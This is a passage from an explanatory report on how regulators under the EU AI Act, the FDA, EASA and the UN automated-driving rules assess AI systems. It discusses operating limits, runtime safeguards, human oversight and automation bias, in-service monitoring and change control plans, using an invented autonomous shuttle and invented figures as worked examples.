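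The shuttle falls under vehicle law instead, so its maker must write an operating manual listing the restrictions and environmental conditions needed for safety, such as "no snow". The maker submits the manual with its application, the authority attaches it to the approval certificate, and the transport operator receives a copy. A separate part of the file must explain how the vehicle stays safe when weather, temperature, dust, water or ice affects its performance. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment also requires the manual to name the people responsible and set out a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as dimmer lamps in a car park.

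The FDA's non-binding draft is the broadest on this point. It recommends that a device's labelling describe all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. In its example, a model's training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and a doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form. It also recommends that the labelling list compatible equipment and explain how losing an input affects performance.

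None of these texts guarantees a useful sentence. The examples below are invented:

| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| Performance may be reduced in adverse weather. | After dark, do not run the shuttle in any rain. In tests at 3.5 to 5 mm an hour, it missed 15 of 75 pedestrians. The duty operator must suspend the service when the depot gauge registers rain. |
| Image quality may affect results. | On X-rays from portable machines, the program found 41 of 50 fractures, compared with 96 of 100 from fixed machines. Read portable images without it. |
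| Results may vary for unusual applications. | For applicants with more than one employer, 18 of 120 recommendations were wrong. Send these cases to a caseworker. |

The usable versions name a condition the reader can recognise, the size of the problem and what to do about it. They can also be challenged. A town could find from its own records that the shuttle does worse than the manual states, whereas no experience could contradict the phrase "may be reduced".

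Adding warnings can make the important ones harder to find. Article 13 requires instructions that are both concise and complete, but a provider worried about lawsuits has reason to favour completeness. If a vehicle manual lists the limit on using the system in rain as item 63 of 80, among routine maintenance advice, the operator may never find it.

### When a warning is not enough

A documented limit can protect the maker at the user's expense. If a vehicle hits a pedestrian in the rain, the maker can point to the manual and blame the operator, even though the maker's detector failed. The pedestrian never saw the manual or agreed to the risk.

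The AI Act addresses part of this objection by ranking the measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. A warning therefore cannot lawfully replace a feasible improvement. The weakness is that most providers of stand-alone systems will decide for themselves what is feasible.

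Warnings are still necessary, because users know things the maker cannot. A hospital knows which of its X-ray machines are portable, and a caseworker can see that an applicant has two jobs. A warning works when the recipient can recognise the condition in time, has the authority to act and has an alternative. The radiologist who reads the portable images without the program meets all three requirements, while a shuttle passenger who notices heavy rain halfway through a trip meets hardly any.

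Even a diligent operator is an unreliable safeguard. Suppose the town has 60 rainy evenings a year and the duty operator suspends the service on 95% of them. The shuttle then runs on the other three. With 40 encounters per evening and a 20% miss rate, the detector would miss 24 people. The operator is also under pressure to keep the service running, since passengers are waiting at the stops and most rainy trips end well.

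A limit needs technical enforcement when breaking it could seriously injure someone, people cannot be expected to notice the condition every time, and a machine can measure it. The shuttle's rain limit meets all three criteria, and the regulation requires enforcement anyway because the shuttle must recognise the edge of its ODD. If no sensor can measure the condition reliably, as may be true of pedestrians with umbrellas, the maker cannot enforce a limit and should not rely on a warning either. It has to improve the detector or keep the shuttle away from situations where the condition is common.

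## Runtime safeguards and the evidence that they work

A runtime safeguard is a mechanism that detects trouble during use or limits its consequences. To enforce its rain limit, for example, the shuttle needs a sensor that measures the rain, software that determines when to stop and brakes that stop the vehicle. An applicant that relies on a runtime safeguard must show that it detects the problem, determines the response in time, brings the system to a safe state and records what happened.

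Suppose a safeguard detects 97% of dangerous situations and makes a timely decision in 98.5% of those. When the decision is timely, the vehicle stops safely in 99.5% of cases. All three steps then succeed in 0.97 × 0.985 × 0.995 ≈ 95% of dangerous situations. If the approval file included only the detection rate, the failure rate would appear to be 3% instead of about 5%.

### Ways to detect trouble

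The simplest checks examine the input before the model uses it. A counter on each camera image reveals a frozen picture, and measures of sharpness and brightness reveal a dirty lens or glare. These checks involve little code, so engineers can test them thoroughly. But the detector can still miss a pedestrian in a sharp, well-lit image, such as someone behind an umbrella.

Other monitors compare current conditions with the ODD. The shuttle has to anticipate an exit from the ODD, and a slow sensor can make the warning come too late. Suppose the rainfall rate is rising by 0.5 mm an hour every minute, and the gauge reports an average over the last five minutes. Its reading is then 1.25 mm an hour too low. If the maker has set the warning at 4 mm an hour to leave a margin, the true rate is already 5.25 mm an hour when the warning comes, which is over the limit.

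Detectors of unfamiliar inputs typically compare the model's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, and flag the image when the difference is large. The maker should test such a detector on kinds of unfamiliar input that its engineers did not use to tune it, for example smoke if they tuned it on snow. The detector may also fail to flag familiar conditions that the model handles badly, such as rainy nights if the training data included plenty of them. A monitor that relies on confidence scores can similarly miss errors if those scores are poorly calibrated.

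A redundant sensor can detect what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on how the software combines their outputs. Suppose the shuttle adds a heat-sensing camera that misses 5% of pedestrians on rainy nights, independently of the main detector's 10%. If the shuttle brakes whenever either sensor detects a person, it fails to brake for 0.5% of pedestrians, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it brakes only when both detect a person, false alarms become rarer, but it fails to brake for 14.5% of pedestrians, more than with the main detector alone.

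Finally, engineers can put conventional limits on the output. An insulin pump can cap the dose, whatever its model calculates. Such limits protect only against extreme errors. When the shuttle's detector misses someone, the system commands the shuttle to continue at 30 km/h, an ordinary output that no such limit would block.

### Runtime assurance

In the Simplex design, a complex controller runs the system while a much simpler one stands by. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a controller derived from the older 747 backs up a more sophisticated one. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for aircraft with complex functions, applies the same idea under the name runtime assurance. The main parts of a runtime assurance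 system are the complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

This approach appeals to applicants because the strictest evidence concerns the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which can be small enough to verify. The complex function could even be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Choosing when to switch to the simple controller is the difficult part. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second must not cross an airfield boundary, and its simple controller can brake at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, and a half-second delay adds 10 more. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 60 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for errors in the drone's measured position and speed. If it switches at 40 metres, the drone will cross the boundary even if the simple controller works perfectly.

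The drone is a favourable case because its monitor needs only position and speed. The shuttle's monitor must also detect pedestrians, because their positions determine when it is safe to switch. A wet lens could hide a person from the monitor as well, and then even a verified braking program would never receive the command to brake.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles makes most of this chain mandatory. The driving system must diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the system must respond safely but may keep driving. If a failure prevents it from driving, or if the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the stopped state described earlier. It must also immediately signal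 a major failure to passengers, any operator and other road users.

During the manoeuvre, the system should aim for a deceleration demand of no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure. The regulation uses other values elsewhere, and they lead to quite different stops from 30 km/h (leaving out reaction time):

| Deceleration | Where the regulation uses it | Time to stop | Distance |
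|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | General limit with standing passengers, absent specific traffic rules | 3.5 s | 14.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | Aim for the minimal risk manoeuvre | 2.1 s | 8.7 m |
| 6 m/s² | Assumed when avoiding a pedestrian | 1.4 s | 5.8 m |

Under the regulation, an emergency may justify exceeding the lowest limit. A gentle stop protects standing passengers, but if the camera has failed, the shuttle travels almost six metres farther without a view of the road. The shuttle's maker should use the hazard analysis to justify whichever value it picks.

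The vehicle may leave the stopped state only after self-checks "or/and" an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. Taken literally, this wording allows a restart after a self-check alone. That is reasonable for a loose cable that the software can test, but a monitor that cannot detect a film of water on the lens will also miss it in the self-check. The maker should also require the rain to stay below the limit for some minutes before a restart, or the shuttle could stop and start repeatedly in a passing shower.

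Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment on automated valet parking, a car that only appears to have left its operational design domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. The manufacturer has to decide how long the system may wait for confirmation. At the permitted maximum of 30 km/h, the car travels about eight metres during each second of waiting.

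The new UN rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would set the deceleration there at 4 m/s² too.

### What EASA and the AI Act ask for

Neither EASA nor the AI Act specifies a manoeuvre, because both cover many kinds of system. EASA's non-binding *Concept Paper* asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD and outputs within their performance limits, and to pass this information to the user. The paper has separate chapters on managing errors and failures.

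Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may, but need not, achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, including those that help identify risky situations. Article 14 requires human oversight, which must include the ability to stop the system in a safe state. None of these articles sets a detection rate or a maximum delay, so a provider that assesses itself must choose those figures.

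The new UN rules for automated driving systems rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case and in-service monitoring, according to the session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Vehicle manufacturers will therefore have to justify their own criteria for a runtime monitor.

### Testing detection and delay

A safeguard needs its own acceptance criteria and test. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous situations in which it intervenes, and its false-alarm rate is how often it intervenes without cause. Both can vary by condition, as the detector's miss rate does.

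The delay matters as much as the detection rate. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of the shuttle, the shuttle reaches them in 1.44 seconds at 30 km/h. Under the braking formula given earlier, braking takes up 0.75 seconds of this, which leaves 0.69 seconds to detect the person and decide to stop. A monitor that collects five images at ten a second and then computes for 0.1 seconds takes about 0.6 seconds, so the shuttle stops less than a metre short of the pedestrian. If one decision in 20 takes 0.8 seconds, the shuttle hits the person in those cases. An average delay would hide them, so the file should also give the delays of the slowest decisions.

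In fault injection, testers cause a fault deliberately and record how the system responds. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's tests include covering a sensor, cutting a sensor's data connection, interrupting the wireless link and disabling a system in the car. The shuttle maker's results might look like this (all figures invented):

| Injected fault | Runs | Detected | Slowest detection |
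|---|---|---|---|
| Camera cable cut | 50 | 50 | 0.1 s |
| Camera image frozen | 50 | 49 | 0.6 s |
| Film of water on the lens | 50 | 31 | 2.4 s |

Like the detector's overall accuracy, the total of 130 in 150 is not very informative, because the maker could raise it by running more tests with cut cables. The water film row is the relevant one for rainy nights. The monitor missed the film in 19 runs, and in the slowest successful run the shuttle travelled 20 metres before reacting.

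### When one cause defeats both

Suppose the shuttle's maker hopes to bring back the rainy nights it had to exclude. It adds a monitor, a second program that looks for any obstacle in the lane and brakes if the detector has not reported one. In the 200 rainy-night encounters, the detector missed 20 pedestrians. The monitor fails to recognise the person in 10 of the 200, or 5%. What this means for safety depends on which ten they are:

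| | Monitor failures among the 20 missed by the detector | Monitor failures among the 180 it found | Pedestrians missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 9 | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| The same wet lens blinds both | 10 | 0 | 10 of 200 (5%) |

If the failures are independent, the unprotected miss rate is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If the monitor fails in half the cases the detector misses, the rate is 10% × 50% = 5%. With 40 encounters per rainy evening, the first rate leaves an average of one pedestrian unprotected every five evenings, and the second leaves two every evening. A file that reported only the monitor's overall failure rate would show 5% in both cases.

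In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. The cause can be a shared lens, a shared power supply, or, in systems that detect people, training data that contains few people with umbrellas. Using sensors that work on different physical principles helps, but does not guarantee independence. For example, rain that obscures a camera's view also cools wet clothing, which makes people harder for a heat sensor to detect.

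The European Commission's regulation lists redundancy and diversity as possible design provisions. A manufacturer that uses a backup must explain how the system switches to it, what built-in checks it has and the limits of its effectiveness. However, the required fault tests simulate a fault in an individual unit, whereas a wet lens can blind both the detector and the monitor without breaking either. The authority must also check some critical scenarios, including objects that are difficult to detect, and could use those to test the two programs together in the rain.

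The maker has to measure how often the monitor fails when the detector misses a pedestrian, and the detector's misses are few. Even the favourable result, one failure in 20 misses, has a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. At the upper end, the two programs would both miss about 2.4% of pedestrians, which exceeds the maker's 2% limit. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails in fewer than 5% of the detector's misses, the maker would need 59 misses without a single monitor failure, which would take about 590 rainy-night encounters. The maker could collect these misses sooner by restaging the missed encounters with dummies, provided the restaged rain affects both programs as real rain does.

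The 2% limit also applies to the detector, which still fails it. To count the monitor, the maker has to set a new criterion for the detector and monitor together and test them against it on fresh data.

### The cost of false stops

A monitor can detect almost every hazard if it stops the vehicle at the slightest sign of one, but it will also cause needless stops, which can injure passengers. A shuttle monitor that checks the road ten times a second for 12 hours a day makes 432,000 checks a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the shuttle makes about four needless stops a day, or nearly 1,600 a year. If one in 2,000 of those stops injures a standing passenger, false alarms cause about 0.8 injuries a year.

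The maker could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose this removes 90% of the false stops but raises the monitor's failure rate from 5% to 15%, with failures still independent of the detector's. False stops would then cause about 0.7 fewer injuries a year. But over 60 rainy evenings with 40 encounters each, both programs would miss 36 pedestrians instead of 12. If one such miss in 100 ends in a collision, the shuttle would hit 0.24 more people a year. On these invented figures, the sensitive setting is better if hitting a pedestrian is worse than about three passenger injuries, which it normally would be. If the false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the less sensitive setting could be better.

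Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping filters out brief false alarms, but it leaves less time to react and does not help when the cause, such as a poster, stays in view. Frequent stops also make people distrust the system. An operator who has cleared 40 false alarms in a week may clear the next alarm without looking.

False stops also fill the event log. The European Commission's regulation requires the driving system to record, among other things, each minimal risk manoeuvre, stopped state and emergency operation, with the time, position, software version and, as appropriate, the reason. It recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps to cover six months. If each of the shuttle's false stops is a minimal risk manoeuvre with two entries, the false stops alone use nearly 1,600 of these. Once the storage is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to the rules on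 how long data must remain available.

Like other incident records, the log leaves out any pedestrian whom both programs miss but the shuttle does not hit. A June proposal for the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event until seven seconds after it. These images would help investigators work out what the system missed, but only if something had triggered the recording.

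### People as safeguards

Many applicants name a person as the final safeguard. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It does not specify how a provider should show that oversight works. An assessing body can ask for the person's detection rate, false-alarm rate and delay, as it can for any other safeguard.

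The FDA distinguishes a device's standalone performance, measured without a user, from the performance of the human-device team. A program that finds 92% of fractures on its own may add nothing if doctors dismiss its correct warnings, and may do harm if they accept its errors. Applicants often measure team performance in a reader study, in which several doctors interpret the same cases with and without the program, usually weeks apart so that they do not remember the cases. The analysis has to account for differences between doctors as well as between cases, because a study with 5,000 readings by five doctors has still sampled only five doctors.

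The accuracy of human reviewers appears to depend heavily on whether the AI's suggestion is correct. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they did not reliably catch wrong suggestions.

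Training people to use AI may not be enough to prevent them from relying on its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. The advice was correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Because the first group had correct advice in every case, some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of trusting bad advice. Separating these effects would require a third group with no advice.

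A benefits office could test whether its caseworkers catch an AI system's errors by adding known errors to their normal workload and removing them before any letters go out. If caseworkers correct 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. At that rate, if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, about 2% of applicants still receive a wrong decision after human review. The office should not announce the test dates, because caseworkers who know that a test is under way will probably catch more errors than usual.

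Human reviewers can also make the same mistake for the same reason. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches. If the second person instead sees the first one's answer and goes along with it 80% of the time, both will confirm 16%.

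The shuttle's remote operator cannot serve as a safeguard when the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian, since nobody in a control room can respond within 0.69 seconds. Under the European Commission's regulation, remote operators do not drive, but they may, for instance, request a minimal risk manoeuvre or confirm that the shuttle can set off again. The manufacturer has to explain what happens if a request for support fails. The authority can include an absent operator in its critical scenarios, but the operator is more likely to be busy than absent. If a cloudburst stops ten shuttles at once and each takes two minutes to clear, the last one waits 18 minutes before the operator turns to it.

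According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules require an automated car to verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. The take-over request is therefore only an extra safeguard, and the manufacturer still has to show that the car can stop safely without help.

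### Whether a strong safeguard can justify a weaker model

The rate of unprotected misses is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the safeguard fails to catch, so halving either number has the same effect. If a simple safeguard is easier to verify than a large neural network, an applicant can reasonably focus on the safeguard and accept a weaker model. EASA's guidance leaves room for this through safety risk mitigation, an additional layer of protection for cases where the applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for assuring and explaining the model.

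A weaker model relies on the safeguard more often. At 40 pedestrian encounters a night, a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians relies on the monitor about four times a night, while one that misses 1% relies on it about twice in five nights. With the weaker detector, any hidden flaw in the monitor therefore has ten times as many chances to hurt someone.

The argument also assumes that there is a safe state to go to. A stopped shuttle is usually safer than a moving one, but not on a level crossing, so the European Commission's regulation calls for "the safest possible place" rather than a safe one. Reports from service may not show how often vehicles stop in unsafe places. In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE noted in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that the UN text does not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe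 location.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller has to fly it until it lands. If a backup controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, the chance that it fails during a shuttle's two-second emergency stop is about one in 18 million. During an aircraft's two-hour flight to the nearest suitable airport, the chance is one in 5,000. The same backup could therefore be adequate for the shuttle but far too unreliable for the aircraft. The aircraft's applicant would then need either a much more reliable backup or a main system that rarely needs one.

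Even software that only processes forms may lack a safe state. A system that screens benefit applications can pass doubtful ones to a caseworker, but applicants receive no benefits while they wait. The wait may be a day if the system refers 2% of cases, but it may be months if a weaker system refers 40%, and some applicants will then be unable to pay their rent.

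## Plans for monitoring and changes that must be ready before approval

Tests before approval cover one version of a system in the surroundings that existed at the time, and both will change. The town may install new street lamps, and the shuttle's maker will release new software. An assessing body therefore needs to know before approval how the maker will detect a fall in performance and test later versions.

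In its draft on AI devices, the FDA says that changes in patient populations, disease patterns and input data may cause a device's performance to fall, and that testing before release may not completely control this risk. Users may also fail to notice the fall. For example, a doctor who sees a program's prediction of an illness months ahead may never learn whether the patient developed it.

### What monitoring has found in hospitals

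Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, that can lower its performance. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) tested a way to look for drift by recording each use of a medical model, including the version, inputs, output and, where possible, what happened to the patient.

At the University Hospital of Bern, the log covered 114 days of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Doctors had reported frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and these early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The researchers then stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

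The log also showed that BEACON's risk estimate fell as a patient's latest laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could see this failure. In New York, where the log covered 791,319 patients over 244 days, a model that predicts whether patients will attend appointments did worse in severe weather.

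BEACON's problems may well have been present from its first day, so they are stronger evidence of gaps in earlier testing than of performance drift. The weather effect was a drop in performance under particular conditions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting drift, cites research showing that even high-performing clinical models can decline unnoticed.

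How soon someone notices a fall in a model's performance depends largely on how often they check. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians often check deployed models manually and sporadically, using average figures. If a hospital checks once a year, a fall that begins at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the yearly check may still miss it if it uses only an average figure.

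### A monitoring plan for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle has approval for all its declared conditions except rainy nights. The part of its monitoring plan that covers dry nights might look like this, with every value invented:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| What the maker measures | Miss rate, false alarms and image brightness |
| How it learns the truth | Staff review 100 randomly chosen encounters a week, using roadside heat-sensing cameras |
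| Threshold | 12 or more misses in four weeks |
| Who acts | The maker's safety manager, without needing anyone's consent |
| Restriction | Night service stops within 24 hours |
| Return to service | After the maker finds the cause and passes a test on new data |

The roadside cameras and the random sample are necessary because the shuttle's own records and passengers' complaints leave out most misses.

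In medicine, the outcomes used to check a system's predictions may not be known until later, and the system itself can change them. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm. Noori and colleagues note that the link between a recommendation and its outcome is often indirect. The data needed for monitoring also belong to the hospital, so a manufacturer that has not arranged access before the sale may be unable to carry out its monitoring plan.

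The threshold balances false alarms against delay. At the tested miss rate of 1.5%, staff would expect six misses among 400 encounters, with about a 2% chance of the 12 or more that would trigger a false alarm. Over 13 checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. If new street lamps doubled the miss rate to 3%, the first full four-week check would have only a 54% chance of detecting the change. During those four weeks, with 23 dry evenings and 40 encounters on each, the detector would miss about 14 more people. Reviewing more encounters would shorten the delay. The maker should state in its file how many extra misses it expects before the threshold is reached.

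Checks on the inputs are faster because nobody has to establish the right answer. The morning after the lamps changed, software could report that the images had become brighter. But brighter images may be easier for the detector, and the FDA recognises that such changes do not always raise concerns about harm. Staff should therefore review more encounters if brightness changes, and restrict the service if misses rise.

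### What each regime requires

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The European Union's 2026 amendments keep the monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so providers must write it before the conformity assessment. The original Act set a February 2026 deadline for a binding template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin, to publish guidance with a template. Providers that complete their documentation before then may have to write the plan without an official template.

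For automated vehicles, the European Union's 2022 regulation specifies the operational data that manufacturers must report to approval authorities. UN News (2026) reported that the new UN rules will also require continuous monitoring and reporting. The details are still under discussion. A May 2026 work list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs included system updates, thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring.

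Whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market, according to the FDA draft. The agency generally does not require one in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device do. For a De Novo device, it may require a plan for the whole device type, and for a PMA device, it may make a plan a condition of approval. Applicants on any route may voluntarily offer a plan to control risk.

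Manufacturers on every route must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. This duty is a poor substitute for monitoring, because people may never recognize a gradual rise in missed fractures as a malfunction. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by Yoo and Bailey, describes the agency's 2025 request for comments on how to measure performance in use and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed on 1 December of that year.

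### Predetermined change control plans

Monitoring often leads to a change, as it did in Bern, and a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specified changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three routes. It is non-binding, but the power to authorise these plans comes from statute. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may make its device "adulterated" or "misbranded", in violation of US law.

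The plan has three parts. The description of modifications specifies each change, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

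Hypothetical cases in the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance show which changes a manufacturer can make under its plan. The manufacturer of a program that analyses skin lesions may extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but needs a new submission to add a heat-sensing camera outside the plan or to offer a version for patients instead of doctors. In another case, the plan covered the change to a program that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needed a new submission because it had to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one it had promised.

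Another of the FDA's cases involves adding X-ray machines to a program that checks feeding tubes. An invented fracture program can show what such a plan needs. The program finds 92% of fractures on the machines it already supports, and its maker wants to add a new model. The plan could contain these rules:

1. The maker collects images of 400 fractures taken with the new machine at several hospitals, and keeps them from its developers.
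2. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share of fractures found must exceed 87%. In practice, the program must find at least 362 of the 400. The maker sets a similar limit for false alarms.
3. If the program passes, the maker updates the labelling and releases the change.
4. Doctors read every image themselves during the introduction. If the program misses 15 or more of the first 100 fractures, the maker withdraws support for the new machine.

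If the program found 356 fractures (89%), it would fail even though that is above 87%. Under the FDA's 2024 text, the manufacturer must commit to recording such a failure and not releasing the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted set of image files. An assessing body should read that explanation sceptically, because a manufacturer that has just failed has an incentive to find one.

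The rollback rule would rarely stop a sound update. If the program still missed 8% of fractures, the chance of 15 or more misses in 100 would be about 1%. If the miss rate had risen to 20%, the rule would catch the problem 92% of the time. At a miss rate of 13%, the highest the maker considers acceptable, it would catch it only about a third of the time. The rule therefore protects patients against a large error in the test, but finding a smaller one requires continued monitoring.

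If the maker also retrains the model, it has to test the old machines again. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be up to two percentage points worse, performance could fall by ten points after five updates.

### Substantial modification and vehicle software

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn during use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

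On paper, the EU approach resembles the American plan, but often no outside body reviews the planned changes. The FDA examines the fracture program's protocol before the maker can use it. A company that sells a hiring tool in the EU does its own assessment, so it can plan to retrain the tool every month and release each version using criteria it set itself. The provider also judges whether an unplanned change affects compliance. A strict provider and a lax one could therefore treat the same update differently.

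Vehicle approval relies more on tracking software versions. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires a manufacturer to change the software identification number when an update to approval-relevant software leads to an extended or new approval. The number helps an inspector check whether a shuttle is running approved software, but it does not include a test protocol or authorise future changes. For driver assistance systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) likewise covers monitoring, software identification and modification of the vehicle type in separate sections.

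Retraining the shuttle's detector to recognise people with umbrellas would therefore mean going back to the authority if the change affects the approval. This is slower than following a plan agreed in advance, and the old version may keep missing those people in the meantime. However, it also lets the authority examine results that did not exist when it approved the first version.

### Monitoring as an excuse for thin evidence

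Critics of this approach fear that a promise to monitor will replace evidence that the applicant should have produced before approval. The concern has some basis in the texts. The FDA draft says that a monitoring plan may help reduce uncertainty during its review, and UNECE's new rules for automated driving rely partly on in-service reporting instead of strict pass/fail tests.

Defenders reply that some risks can be discovered only in use. No test in 2026 could include street lamps that a town will buy in 2029, or show how caseworkers will treat a program's advice after seeing it for two years. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, accordingly describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than final validation of the technology.

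That reply justifies monitoring for changes that nobody could have tested, but it doesn't justify skipping a test that the maker could have run. If the shuttle had gone into service on rainy nights untested, monitoring would have found its 10% miss rate quickly, but only while the shuttle was missing about four pedestrians an evening. The maker could have found the same weakness by testing with dummies and sprinklers.

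Monitoring is also a weak safeguard against rare deaths. Ten shuttles that each run 12 hours a day complete 43,800 hours a year. Even if their death rate were 100 times the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the first death would come after more than two years on average. If the plan relied on deaths to reveal the problem, the service would keep running all that time. The maker therefore has to track misses and near misses and justify, before approval, how it will use them.

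An authority can limit the harm from unknown risks by allowing two shuttles at first and adding more as results come in. It should set the conditions for expanding the service or stopping it in the original approval. Once the town has sold its minibuses and passengers depend on the shuttle, suspending the service will be much harder than delaying its start.

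## How assessing bodies examine the file and what approval records show

An assessing body sees only the results that the maker put in the file. It did not choose the shuttle's test evenings or mark the pedestrians in the images, so it has to check how the maker produced the final table before relying on it.

### What the file contains

The AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's design as well as its test results. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe its main design choices and assumptions, the sources of its data, and its methods for labelling and cleaning the data, and explain why its metrics suit the system. It must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. For example, a provider that accepted more false alarms to reduce misses should explain that decision, which an assessor can then question.

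The European Union's 2026 amendments allow small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", to give this information on a simplified form. The Commission must draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The requirements for the system stay the same, so a notified body may have to ask a small company for details that a full file would have contained.

A provider also needs a quality management system. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, the system includes written procedures for design, testing, data handling, changes and incident reports, and a division of responsibilities among managers and staff. The provider must also specify how often it tests.

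The FDA's non-binding draft guidance divides the AI material in a US marketing submission into sections that include the device description, risk assessment, data management, validation, cybersecurity and a public summary. For a 510(k), the agency generally does not assess whether the company complies with the quality system rules, although it may use documents produced under those rules as evidence about the device. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body must examine both the company's quality system and the product's documentation.

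EASA's non-binding concept paper organizes the evidence by objectives that an applicant should achieve, and largely leaves the method open. For a trained model, the objectives cover the requirements, the data, the training and the verification of the result. They also require a second verification after engineers have converted the model for the aircraft's computer, because the converted version may behave differently. EASA's formally proposed specifications would first support AI in the aviation fields named in Article 108 of the AI Act.

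The UN's 2026 automated driving rules organise the file around a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft rules, notes that they include requirements such as not causing a collision but no numerical performance limits, so an authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's own limits are strict enough.

Conventional vehicle rules still apply. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum also amended about ninety older regulations so that they work for automated vehicles, including future designs without a steering wheel or pedals.

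### One claim about the shuttle

The shuttle's first test on dry nights, with 12 misses in 800 encounters, did not establish that the detector met its 2% limit. Suppose the maker has since run a larger test, with 90 misses in 6,000 encounters over 150 evenings. The miss rate is again 1.5%, but the 95% interval now runs only from 1.2% to 1.8%. The corresponding part of the safety case might look like this, with all figures invented:

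| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry nights in the mapped district, the detector misses no more than 2% of pedestrians. |
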